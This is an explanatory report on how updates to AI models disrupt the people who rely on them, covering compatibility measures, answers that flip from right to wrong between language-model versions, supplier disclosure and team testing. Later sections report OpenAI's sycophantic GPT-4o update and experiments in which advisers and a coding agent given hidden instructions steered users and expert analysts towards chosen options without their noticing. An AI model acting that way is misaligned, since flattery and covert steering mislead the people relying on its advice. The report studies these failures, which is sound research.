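Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would fail to repay. For each task, they trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The new models were better at ranking people by risk, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and the highest from a small neural network, both on the hospital data.

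A compatibility score of 0.40 means that the new model is wrong about 60% of the patients the old model got right. If the old model was right about more than 62.5% of patients, the new one must have been less accurate overall. This can happen even though the new model ranks patients by risk better, because the compatibility score, unlike the measure of ranking, depends on the cutoff that turns a risk estimate into a yes or no.

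*Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which two models both rank a small group of patients perfectly, but the compatibility score is 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the new model's cutoff. Badly placed cutoffs may therefore account for some of the low scores in the 2019 results. Those results also came from increasing the training data from 200 examples to 5,000, which is a bigger change than many routine updates.

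To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues changed what training rewards. Developers commonly train a classifier to minimise the log loss, L = −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The loss is zero when the model is certain and right, and grows as p falls. It ignores the old model, so training has no reason to preserve its right answers. The new version adds a penalty, with a weight λ that the developer chooses:

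loss = L + λ × L, if the old model got the case right

loss = L, if the old model got it wrong

A case that the old model got right therefore counts 1 + λ times. When λ is 3, a mistake on such a case carries four times the penalty of an equally confident mistake on a case the old model also got wrong.

As λ rises, compatibility improves. The new model loses little accuracy at low values of λ, but the loss becomes much steeper at high values. This makes sense because a very high λ weakens the training signal to fix the cases the old model got wrong, and any improvement has to come from those cases. Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well. The old model was less accurate, and its probabilities were a poor guide.

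Like the score, the penalty gives new errors on younger patients the same weight as new errors on the elderly, although the doctor would catch most of the errors on younger patients. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to fix this by adapting the penalty to each user. In one test, eight versions of the method changed the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by −6% to +10% on average, and the results varied widely between users.

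Hospitals often use models to rank patients instead of giving a yes or no, so Ötles and colleagues designed a score for rankings. They take pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived, keep the pairs that the old model ranked correctly, and calculate the share that the new model also ranks correctly. Training with a penalty based on this score raised the score by 0.019 (uncertainty range 0.005 to 0.035) on intensive-care records, without significantly worsening the model's overall ranking. The improvement is small, and the records can't show whether a clinician would benefit from it.

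### Right answers that language models lose

Language model researchers use the term "negative flip" for an answer that goes from right to wrong between versions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give the example of a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen 3, chose the howler monkey.

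*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), an early Apple study of such losses, adapted successive versions of several small models to the same tasks. On a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, replacing Meta's Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy only from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong, so about 10.4% must have gone from wrong to right.

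To reduce these losses, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of the new model. Where the adapted model would predict the next piece of text wrongly, training moved its predictions towards the old model's. Elsewhere, training moved them towards the new model's. This cut the share of answers that went from right to wrong by about 40%, to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose to 79.5%, so part of the reduction came from making fewer errors overall. But total errors fell by only about 24%, so the adapter also preserved the old model's right answers in particular.

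Echterhoff and colleagues argue that replacing one wrong answer with another can matter too, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. A radiologist who knows that her AI always marks a particular growth line as a fracture can ignore that mark, but a new mistake may mislead her.

Researchers calculate the rate of right-to-wrong changes in two ways. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 1 minus the compatibility score. Echterhoff and colleagues divide by the number of all cases. The table shows how different the results can be. It includes updates from a 2026 study in which language models graded passages for relevance to search queries, with human grades as the standard.

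| Update and task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Lost, of all answers | Lost, of the old model's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, text continuation | 73% | 73% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, text continuation | 32% | 70% | 2.5% | 8% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 3% | 30% | 2.0% | 59% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, relevance | about 23% | about 38% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, relevance | about 58% | about 37% | 28.0% | about 48% |
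| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, relevance | about 48% | about 49% | 2.3% | about 5% |

Echterhoff and colleagues found that right answers turned wrong more often when the gain in accuracy was small. That pattern depends partly on whether the lost answers are measured as a share of all answers or of the answers the old model got right. On school maths, the answers that Microsoft's Phi 1.5 got wrong and its predecessor had got right were only 2% of all answers, but more than half of the predecessor's right answers. The share of the old model's right answers that were lost (last column) is more informative for an operator who had learned when to trust that model.

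The relevance results come from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* by Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), who kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. They describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments, but their figures are consistent only if it is a share of all judgments. The loss rate was 6.7% when moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% when moving back. The difference of about 15 points matches the difference in the two models' accuracy, as it must if both rates are shares of all judgments. The update to GPT-5 mini therefore lost nearly half of GPT-4o mini's correct judgments.

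Yet the same update improved accuracy when Yu and colleagues instructed the model to work through a set of questions about each passage. On one of the two test sets, exact agreement with the human grades rose from 39% to 45% with these instructions but fell from 56% to 36% with the simpler ones. A supplier's own tests may therefore be a poor guide to how an update will affect a hospital that has written its own instructions.

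Changing one component can cause similar losses. Some AI advisers search a collection of documents before they answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced the search method and measured whether the new one still found documents that supported the answer. In all 45 conditions, the new method succeeded on more queries overall but failed on some that had worked before.

An operator could adapt more easily if the losses fell in an area she could recognise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such areas by asking small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 questions ten times each. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5, but it was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but did worse in law, so a lawyer who chose it for its higher average would have got worse answers than before. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law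 and psychology but did worse in physics.

Some of the apparent losses could be due to chance. Cacioli reports that Qwen's 254 losses were within the range that randomly swapping the version labels would produce. But swapping labels turns losses into gains without making any change smaller, so it is a poor test of whether the changes were real. The size of the changes is better evidence. Among the Qwen questions that changed reliably, the typical change was nine answers out of ten, far more than repeating a question would be expected to produce.

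Repeating each question matters because language models can answer the same question differently. For the Llama update, asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. Rates from single runs, including those in the table above, are therefore rough estimates of how many answers have really changed.

Scores on broader tests can also fall between versions. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four families of open models through three generations and tested them for truthfulness, bias and similar qualities. The newer model scored worse in 47.5% of the comparisons between consecutive generations. Each score came from only 200 questions, so some of the declines may be noise.

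An update may also reverse an earlier loss. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that GPT-5 was much worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back advice in emotional-support conversations, and that GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. Someone who had adapted to GPT-5 would have had to adapt again to GPT-5.4.

These studies test language models without operators, so they measure how often an update could mislead someone, not how often it does. Operators usually have to find out for themselves what an update has made worse, because suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose this, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out.

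Software could help by flagging the answers most likely to have gone from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs on small open models, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. No single sign worked best for every task and update. On multiple-choice questions, low confidence from the new model was a good warning sign when the old model was known to have been right. Operators seldom know this, and without that knowledge, low confidence was only slightly better than guessing.

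They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This recovers some correct answers lost in the update but gives up some of the new model's improvements. It produced a clear net gain in only one of their three examples, a programming test where the gain was 1.8 percentage points.

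## Do people notice an update, and does telling them help?

People often cannot tell when the model behind an AI adviser has been replaced. Telling them helps only if they also learn which cases the new model gets wrong. Suppliers rarely provide that information, and researchers have tested few ways of presenting it.

### Can people tell when a model has changed?

In the main experiment in *What Lies Beneath?*, 252 online participants tried to identify people in American Civil War portraits. For each portrait, a face recognition model searched a database and returned a ranked list of photos that might show the same person. Participants then decided which photos matched the portrait. They did this eight times, nearly always with a new portrait. Each time, the software randomly used either a Microsoft model from 2017 or one from 2021, and participants were not told which.

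From the second search on, participants judged whether the model was the same one as in the previous search. They were right in 48.9% of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% of those where it had not. Someone who answered "changed" at random 60% of the time would get almost the same results, so participants' higher accuracy when the model had changed only shows that they leaned towards that answer. The paper instead concludes that they were better at spotting a change than at noticing that the model had stayed the same.

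Participants had two strong clues, but neither significantly affected their answers. The first was the number of results. The old model returned an average of 378 photos and the new one only 20, and the screen showed the result counts for both searches together. The second was how long each search had taken, which the screen also showed. For some participants, the researchers had slowed one of the models to 12 seconds. Participants relied instead on how accurate each model had seemed, which is a poor guide when the portraits differ, because disappointing results may come from a difficult portrait. Radiologists have the same problem because they rarely see the same X-ray before and after an update.

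Yet participants rated the new model as more accurate on average (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100). A hospital might therefore detect a change by combining many users' ratings, even if no single user could.

### Did the better model help people who didn't know about it?

The new model was much better at ranking correct matches near the top of the list, with an average precision of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the old model. But participants' recall, the share of the correct matches in the list that they found, rose only from 56% to 63%. With either model, about 81% of the matches they declared were correct. When the list contained no correct match, their false positive rate was 25% with the old model and 28% with the new one, not a significant difference.

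The paper calls this improvement minimal, but that probably understates the benefit, because participants' recall counts only matches that the model had put in the list. In the researchers' benchmark, the old model retrieved 54% of the correct matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying these figures by participants' recall suggests that people found about 30% of all correct matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. These estimates are rough because the averages come from different sets of searches.

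With the new model, participants also scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent 17 seconds less on each search, and their odds of declaring a match rose by 46%. Much of this was reasonable, because the new model's lists were shorter and contained more of the correct matches. But participants didn't need to know that the model had changed to respond this way. When they believed it had changed, they scrolled through about two more results than when they didn't, but otherwise behaved almost the same.

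The experiment can't show how much harm outdated habits do, because participants had little time to form any. Each participant used each model for about four searches, in random order. A radiologist who has worked with one model for a year might notice a change more easily, but would also have more to unlearn.

### What did regular users make of a new model?

The second study in *What Lies Beneath?* followed ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying historical photos. In April 2023, the site added the new model alongside the old one, with a button to switch between them. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photos with both models and kept a diary. They knew which model was new but nothing else about it.

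The users preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Several liked the new model's shorter lists, while one enjoyed searching through the old model's longer ones. Each model found at least one match that the other missed, so using both made sense.

Users had conflicting theories about how the models worked. One thought the new model focused on eyes and noses, another on facial hair and a third on hairstyles. Two thought the old model paid attention to the soldiers' caps. Another decided that the new model could read writing on the photos. Two thought the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to return results.

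Nobody tested whether these theories were right or whether they affected users' accuracy. The theories could do harm if, for example, someone who thought the new model ignored caps stopped checking whether a cap had caused an error. The label "new" may also have influenced people's preferences. The researchers suggest testing this by giving people a worse model and calling it an improvement.

### What if only the explanations change?

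An update can change the reasons a model gives for an answer even when the answer stays the same. Wang and Yin (2023) isolated this effect in *Watch Out for Updates*. Participants judged 15 cases with an AI's help, heard that it was being updated, and then judged 15 more. The AI highlighted the two features that had counted most towards each recommendation. After the update, one group saw the same two features the old model would have highlighted, a second group usually saw one of them replaced, and a third usually saw both replaced. Every group got the same recommendations, and nobody learned which were right.

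In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most of them presumably knew little about. How much the explanations changed had no reliable effect on their trust or satisfaction.

Another 806 people predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. For about half of them, the update replaced features in the explanations that seemed irrelevant, such as the borrower's state, with more sensible ones, such as income. When the update replaced nearly all the features, satisfaction was about 0.4 standard deviations higher than when it replaced none. For the other half, the explanations became less sensible, and satisfaction was about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Stated trust changed in the same directions but by less, and the uncertainty ranges narrowly included no effect.

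None of this reliably changed how often participants' final answers matched the AI's. A hospital that surveyed its staff after such an update might therefore see trust fall and wrongly conclude that staff had stopped following the AI's advice. But Wang and Yin measured reliance by this agreement rate, which is too coarse to rule out a small effect.

Wang and Yin also analysed the participants who had best understood the old explanations. The more these people thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model was, although they had no feedback on its accuracy. The researchers suspect that people expect updates to be improvements. If so, simply announcing an update could make people rely on a model more when they should be checking it again. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because every participant heard about the update.

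### Does an unexplained update take longer to learn?

Suppose an updated model gives a doctor a different prediction for a patient who closely resembles one she saw last month. She has to weigh her own opinion, the old model's answer and the new one's. Hatherley argues that update opacity leaves her unable to tell whether the new answer corrects a mistake or introduces one. She may accept it because it comes from the latest version, or because she is too tired to work out which answer is right. Hatherley also expects her to take longer to relearn when to trust the model if she doesn't know how its reasoning has changed.

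One objection is that human experts also change their advice, and doctors often follow revised guidelines without knowing why they changed. Hatherley replies that a colleague can explain a change of mind, that small updates can dramatically change a model's answers, and that one model may influence millions of decisions. He also accepts that unexplained changes in human advice do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent changes to the guidance on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

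The experiments support parts of this argument. Participants in the photo study could not tell when the model had changed, and Wang and Yin's results are consistent with people assuming that newer models are better. But in Hatherley's example, the doctor notices that the answer is different. In practice, a doctor may see only one version's answer to each case and so have no reason to ask whether an update changed it.

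The claim about slower relearning is less certain. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' game learned a new error boundary from feedback alone, so people can manage without an explanation when they see a clear outcome after every decision. An explanation might matter more to a doctor who rarely learns whether a prediction was right. To test this, researchers could give three groups the same harmful update, telling the first group nothing, telling the second only that the model had changed, and describing the new errors to the third. They could then count how many cases each group needs to recover.

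### What do suppliers tell people now?

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to language models disclose about changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and eight published release notes, but the notes mostly covered new models and prices. Only three or four of the companies (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing versions behave, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

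A model's name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to successive models over ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek listed these in its release notes, but someone who only used the program would have seen the same name throughout. None of the seven companies with a consumer chatbot disclosed exactly which version it was running.

A hospital can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version instead of a name that automatically switches to the latest model, a distinction Abraham and Bucknall make. Even then, the supplier might change the standing instructions or safety filters around the model. One rater assigned the scores, although a second researcher checked the evidence. The scores measure only what companies disclose, not how many silent changes occurred or whether anyone noticed them.

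Car makers release updates in much the same way. Tesla's *Software Updates*, a page of its owner's manual, tells drivers to read the release notes on the touchscreen after an update and says they can't return to an earlier version. CleanTechnica (2025), a news site, reported that an outside hacker had found an update in which alerts for drowsiness and lane drifting began suggesting that drivers switch on the car's self-driving feature. A driver still has to supervise that feature, so the alerts encouraged people to rely on it when they were least fit to supervise it.

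An update can also create a sudden danger. *What Lies Beneath?* describes a car that swerved towards a highway median after a September 2023 release of Tesla's self-driving software, forcing the driver to intervene. Other drivers reported similar problems.

In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), some Tesla users said they tried each new release on the same stretches of road. If the automation repeatedly did something bad on one stretch, one driver would not use it there until the next update. Testing on the same roads avoids the main difficulty in the photo experiment, because drivers see how both versions handle them. But drivers learn little about other roads this way, and testing on public roads puts other people at risk.

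*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) argues that long-term driving studies should include software updates and check whether drivers recognise the system's new limits. It adds that an update can also lead to errors in a car that records a driver's habits, because that record may no longer apply.

### What should a notice contain?

The hypothetical doctor from earlier uses a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The update cut the model's errors from 50 to 20 per 1,000 patients, but all 20 are now among the 300 elderly patients, whose predictions she had learned not to check. She still catches 80% of the errors in the predictions she checks. The table shows how different notices about the update might affect her if she responds as described.

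| What she learns | What she does | Patients she checks | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keeps her old habits | 700 | 20 |
| The model has changed | Checks everyone to be safe | 1,000 | 4 |
| Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98% | Keeps her old habits | 700 | 20 |
| The new errors are on elderly patients | Checks only elderly patients | 300 | 4 |
| Both versions' predictions for each patient | Checks patients on whom they differ | 70 | 4 |

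Telling a doctor that the model has been updated, without saying what changed, protects her patients only if she then checks every one of them, which few busy doctors could do for long. It may also raise her trust in the model. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites an earlier experiment by Pareek and colleagues, which found that telling people about an update could help restore their trust after a model had failed. Restoring trust is useful if the update fixed the problem, but dangerous if it didn't.

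Developers could use release notes to tell the doctor where the new errors are, but many notes give only an overall improvement, which wouldn't help her in this example. None of the experiments described in this section tested release notes. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that a warning about an AI's error rate helps people resist its wrong advice. But that AI wasn't updated, so the finding doesn't show whether people would give up habits they had learned from an older version.

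Hatherley proposes "update cards" that would list changes in a model's performance, limitations and error boundary. He doubts that developers could keep them current for a system that changes every other day, or that busy users could absorb them. He also suggests explaining why two versions gave different answers to similar cases, but warns that such explanations would only approximate the models' reasoning and could make people overconfident.

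In a later paper, *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue that suppliers should tell users only about changes large enough to affect how they rely on the system. Whether users are told about an update then depends on what the supplier measures. The doctor's update would count as an improvement under a threshold for overall accuracy, but would trigger a warning under a threshold for elderly patients, because accuracy on them has fallen from 100% to 93%. They include changes in performance on particular groups among those that can matter, but leave the choice of measures and thresholds to be justified for each system.

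Solomon and colleagues provide the most direct test of showing people examples of an update's behaviour. In their study, 280 online participants trained a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then proposed an updated version. One group received only a text notice. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The comparison used the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

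When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the board they had just corrected. Seeing the corrected board helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board, but it led them to accept most of the harmful updates. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users which they liked would not have shown a supplier which method was better.

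The group that saw the biggest difference also ended with the best agents, which scored 9.8 on average, compared with 9.0 for the group that saw random boards and 8.1 for the group that got only a notice. The comparison with the notice-only group is unfair because that group had to accept every update, including the harmful ones. The comparison with random boards is better evidence that the choice of boards matters.

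Such examples would be harder to choose for the doctor. The researchers could calculate exactly how well each version played, but a hospital would need past patients with known outcomes. A single striking example could also mislead her if the update helped most patients but failed badly on one. A small set of examples from each group of patients would be safer, though none of these studies tested that. *AutoPreview* (2021) proposes a tool that would show drivers how an updated autopilot is likely to behave before they buy or install it.

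Running both versions for a while gives the doctor examples from her own work. In the hypothetical case, the two versions disagree on 70 patients, the 50 the old model got wrong and the 20 the new one gets wrong. Since each prediction is either yes or no, one version must be wrong whenever they differ. She can concentrate on these patients, and may learn from their outcomes that the new model is weaker on the elderly. But the method can't reveal errors that both versions make. If the new model's 20 errors had all been among the old model's 50, comparing the two would have flagged none of them.

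The diary study shows that people will use two versions side by side and that each version can find matches the other misses. But it recorded only preferences and impressions, so it can't show that comparing them made anyone more accurate. A hospital that wanted to try this would need to keep access to the old model, which is easiest to arrange before the switch.

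## What if an update changes the way the model gives advice?

An update can change how people rely on a model even if its accuracy stays the same. The new version may sound more certain, write more fluently or at greater length, or agree more readily with what the user already thinks. When two answers are defensible, it may favour a different one than the old version did. A supplier that tests only accuracy will not notice these changes.

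### The same answers in different words

Suppose the radiologist's AI writes a one-sentence answer about each X-ray, and 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. It hedges in 300 of the 1,000, with phrases such as "possible fracture", and those 300 include 80 of the 100 errors. The radiologist has learned to check the hedged answers and accept the rest, and she catches 80% of the errors in the answers she checks. The supplier then changes only the wording of the answers, and she continues to check the hedged ones and accept the rest.

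| | Old version | New version never hedges | New version hedges on a random 300 | New version always hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| X-rays she checks | 300 | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Errors she misses | 36 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

All the versions give the same answers, so each update has a perfect compatibility score of 1. When the new version hedges at random, she does as much checking as before but misses more than twice as many errors, because the hedged answers are no longer more likely to be wrong than the others. When it always hedges, she misses the fewest errors only if she keeps checking every X-ray, but she would more likely start to ignore the hedges.

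The example assumes that she takes the AI's wording at face value, but doctors don't always do so. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with an AI that outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, and they frequently overrode its confident predictions. A more confident tone might have little effect on doctors like these.

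Longer or more fluent explanations could make people more willing to follow a model's advice, whether right or wrong, without helping them judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and Wang and Yin's experiments can't confirm this, because neither varied only the tone or length of an explanation. To isolate the effect of tone or length, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same answers in either the old or the new wording, then count how often each group follows the right answers and how often it follows the wrong ones.

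### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

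The cause was partly a change in training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

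Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model on subjects such as maths and coding, as well as on its personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It went ahead because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

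The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By late Sunday, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes had described them in too little detail.

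After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for users, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's accounts are good evidence that a model's manner can change without a supplier's tests catching it. But they can't show how much people's reliance changed, because they contain no figures on how often people acted on the model's advice before and after the update.

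An update that makes a model always agree with its user could erase the benefit of its advice. In the earlier worked example on measures of reliance, working alone, the radiologist was right on 70% of X-rays and the AI on 80%, and together they reached 83%. If she told the updated AI her first answer and it always agreed, she would never change her mind, and her accuracy would fall back to 70%. The AI would still score 80% if the supplier tested it without telling it her opinion.

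She might also come to rely on it more, as people did in Lu and Yin's experiment when an AI had agreed with them.

Users' ratings may not reveal that an update has made the advice worse. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people make everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral, and two had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, the advisers with hidden instructions raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five to eight times. Yet on emotional decisions, 86.5% of people called one of these advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. The gap was larger on financial decisions, at 86.8% compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The researchers changed both the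 quality and the style of the advice, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of style.

### An agent that favours one of two defensible options

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the methods for working out whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.8.

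The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members, about 40% of whom had joined the service. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four choices about the analysis and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

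| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time between farms that joined and farms that did not | Compare the farms directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to assess | Only those that joined | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
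| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

Both options were defensible in each case, but each of the first four decisions could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article. A change of that size could easily push the result across the board's threshold.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision by each analyst. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know the agent had been assigned a side.

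On the four decisions about the analysis, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so someone who ignored the agent would still match it about half the time. Analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions.

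Part of the explanation is that many analysts had not yet formed a view. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a side in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst never took a side or asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, notes that more experience, more education or less trust in AI did not reliably protect them.

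The agent's assigned side had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend the option the agent favoured, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only 50 analysts, the true effect could be zero or about twice as large.

But by then, the earlier choices had already shaped the estimate the recommendation depended on. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the side assigned to the agent on each of those four choices to predict whether an analyst would recommend expanding or ending the service. Their predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

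The analysts later remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The trial could not distinguish analysts who were persuaded by an argument from those who just went along with it. Either way, a manager who read these explanations would have learned little about the agent's influence.

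The trial was limited to one session with one model, on one task with invented data. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, so its influence may have been stronger than an ordinary agent's. The trial did not test an update, and it could not measure over-reliance in the usual sense, because that requires a task with a correct answer.

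### If a new version prefers the other option

Models can have consistent preferences without hidden instructions. KIberblick reports that when researchers gave an agent no side to argue for, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) likewise found that AI agents meant to represent individual people gave more uniform answers than the people themselves.

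A new version with different preferences would probably shift many users' decisions in the same direction at once, though this is an inference from the trial rather than one of its findings. If 1,000 analysts faced the same choice and responded as strongly as those in the trial, about 860 would choose the option the old version favoured. After an update that reversed the model's preference, only about 140 would choose it, although the evidence had not changed. The shift would be smaller if the agent argued less forcefully.

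Sharing a model also makes a second opinion less informative. Suppose two analysts work separately on a question where experts are evenly divided. Without AI, they should agree about half the time. If both use an agent that favours the same option, and each follows it 86% of the time, they agree in

0.86² + 0.14² = 76%

of cases. A board that asked for both opinions might take their agreement as confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, according to IT之家, and add that it could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

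An AI agent can make different choices and still reach nearly the same conclusion. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents data that many teams of researchers had already used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs had been a major reason their results differed. When the agents' instructions stated an anti-immigration belief, the agents changed some of their methods, but each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The experiment changed the agents' instructions but not their models, so a model update could still have a larger effect.

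### Is it a mistake to follow the agent?

If both options are defensible, an analyst who follows a competent agent has arguably made no error. People often adopt a senior colleague's method or their field's usual practice without working through the alternatives, which leaves them more time for harder questions.

The agent may also have improved the analysts' work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. But according to 新智元, only 11 analysts worked without AI, and they had chosen to do so. They may have differed from the others in ways that affected the quality of their work, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the agent.

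People who defer to an agent also need to be able to tell when it isn't competent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so they could break the task down and examine the agent's work.

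One outcome in the farming trial, recommending a policy that contradicted the analyst's own estimate, would be a mistake whichever method the analyst preferred. Analysts did this 23 percentage points more often when the agent favoured the contradictory policy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

The board can be misled even if no analyst makes an error. Suppose one defensible set of choices puts the benefit of the advisory service at 2%, which would lead the board to end it, and another puts the benefit at 6%, which would lead the board to expand it. The board needs to know that the estimate depends on the method, but an analyst who has considered only the agent's preferred options can't tell them that. Several analysts working independently would probably reveal the problem by disagreeing. Analysts who share an agent might all report 2%, then all report 6%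 after an update, and the board could wrongly conclude that the service had improved.

KIberblick reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest agents should present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, since analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. Turner recommends having the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. An analyst who signs the report should then be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. In the farming example, the board would learn that the estimate ranged from 2% to 6%, whichever version of the agent the analyst had used.

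## What does testing people and AI together reveal that testing the model misses?

A model test scores the AI's answers on a set of cases. A team test scores the decisions operators make with the AI, so the result also depends on how many of its mistakes they correct and how many of its right answers they overrule. Team tests are slower and more expensive because people have to work through every case, but they are worth running if their results differ from those of model tests, as they have in many experiments.

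### How much does the person add?

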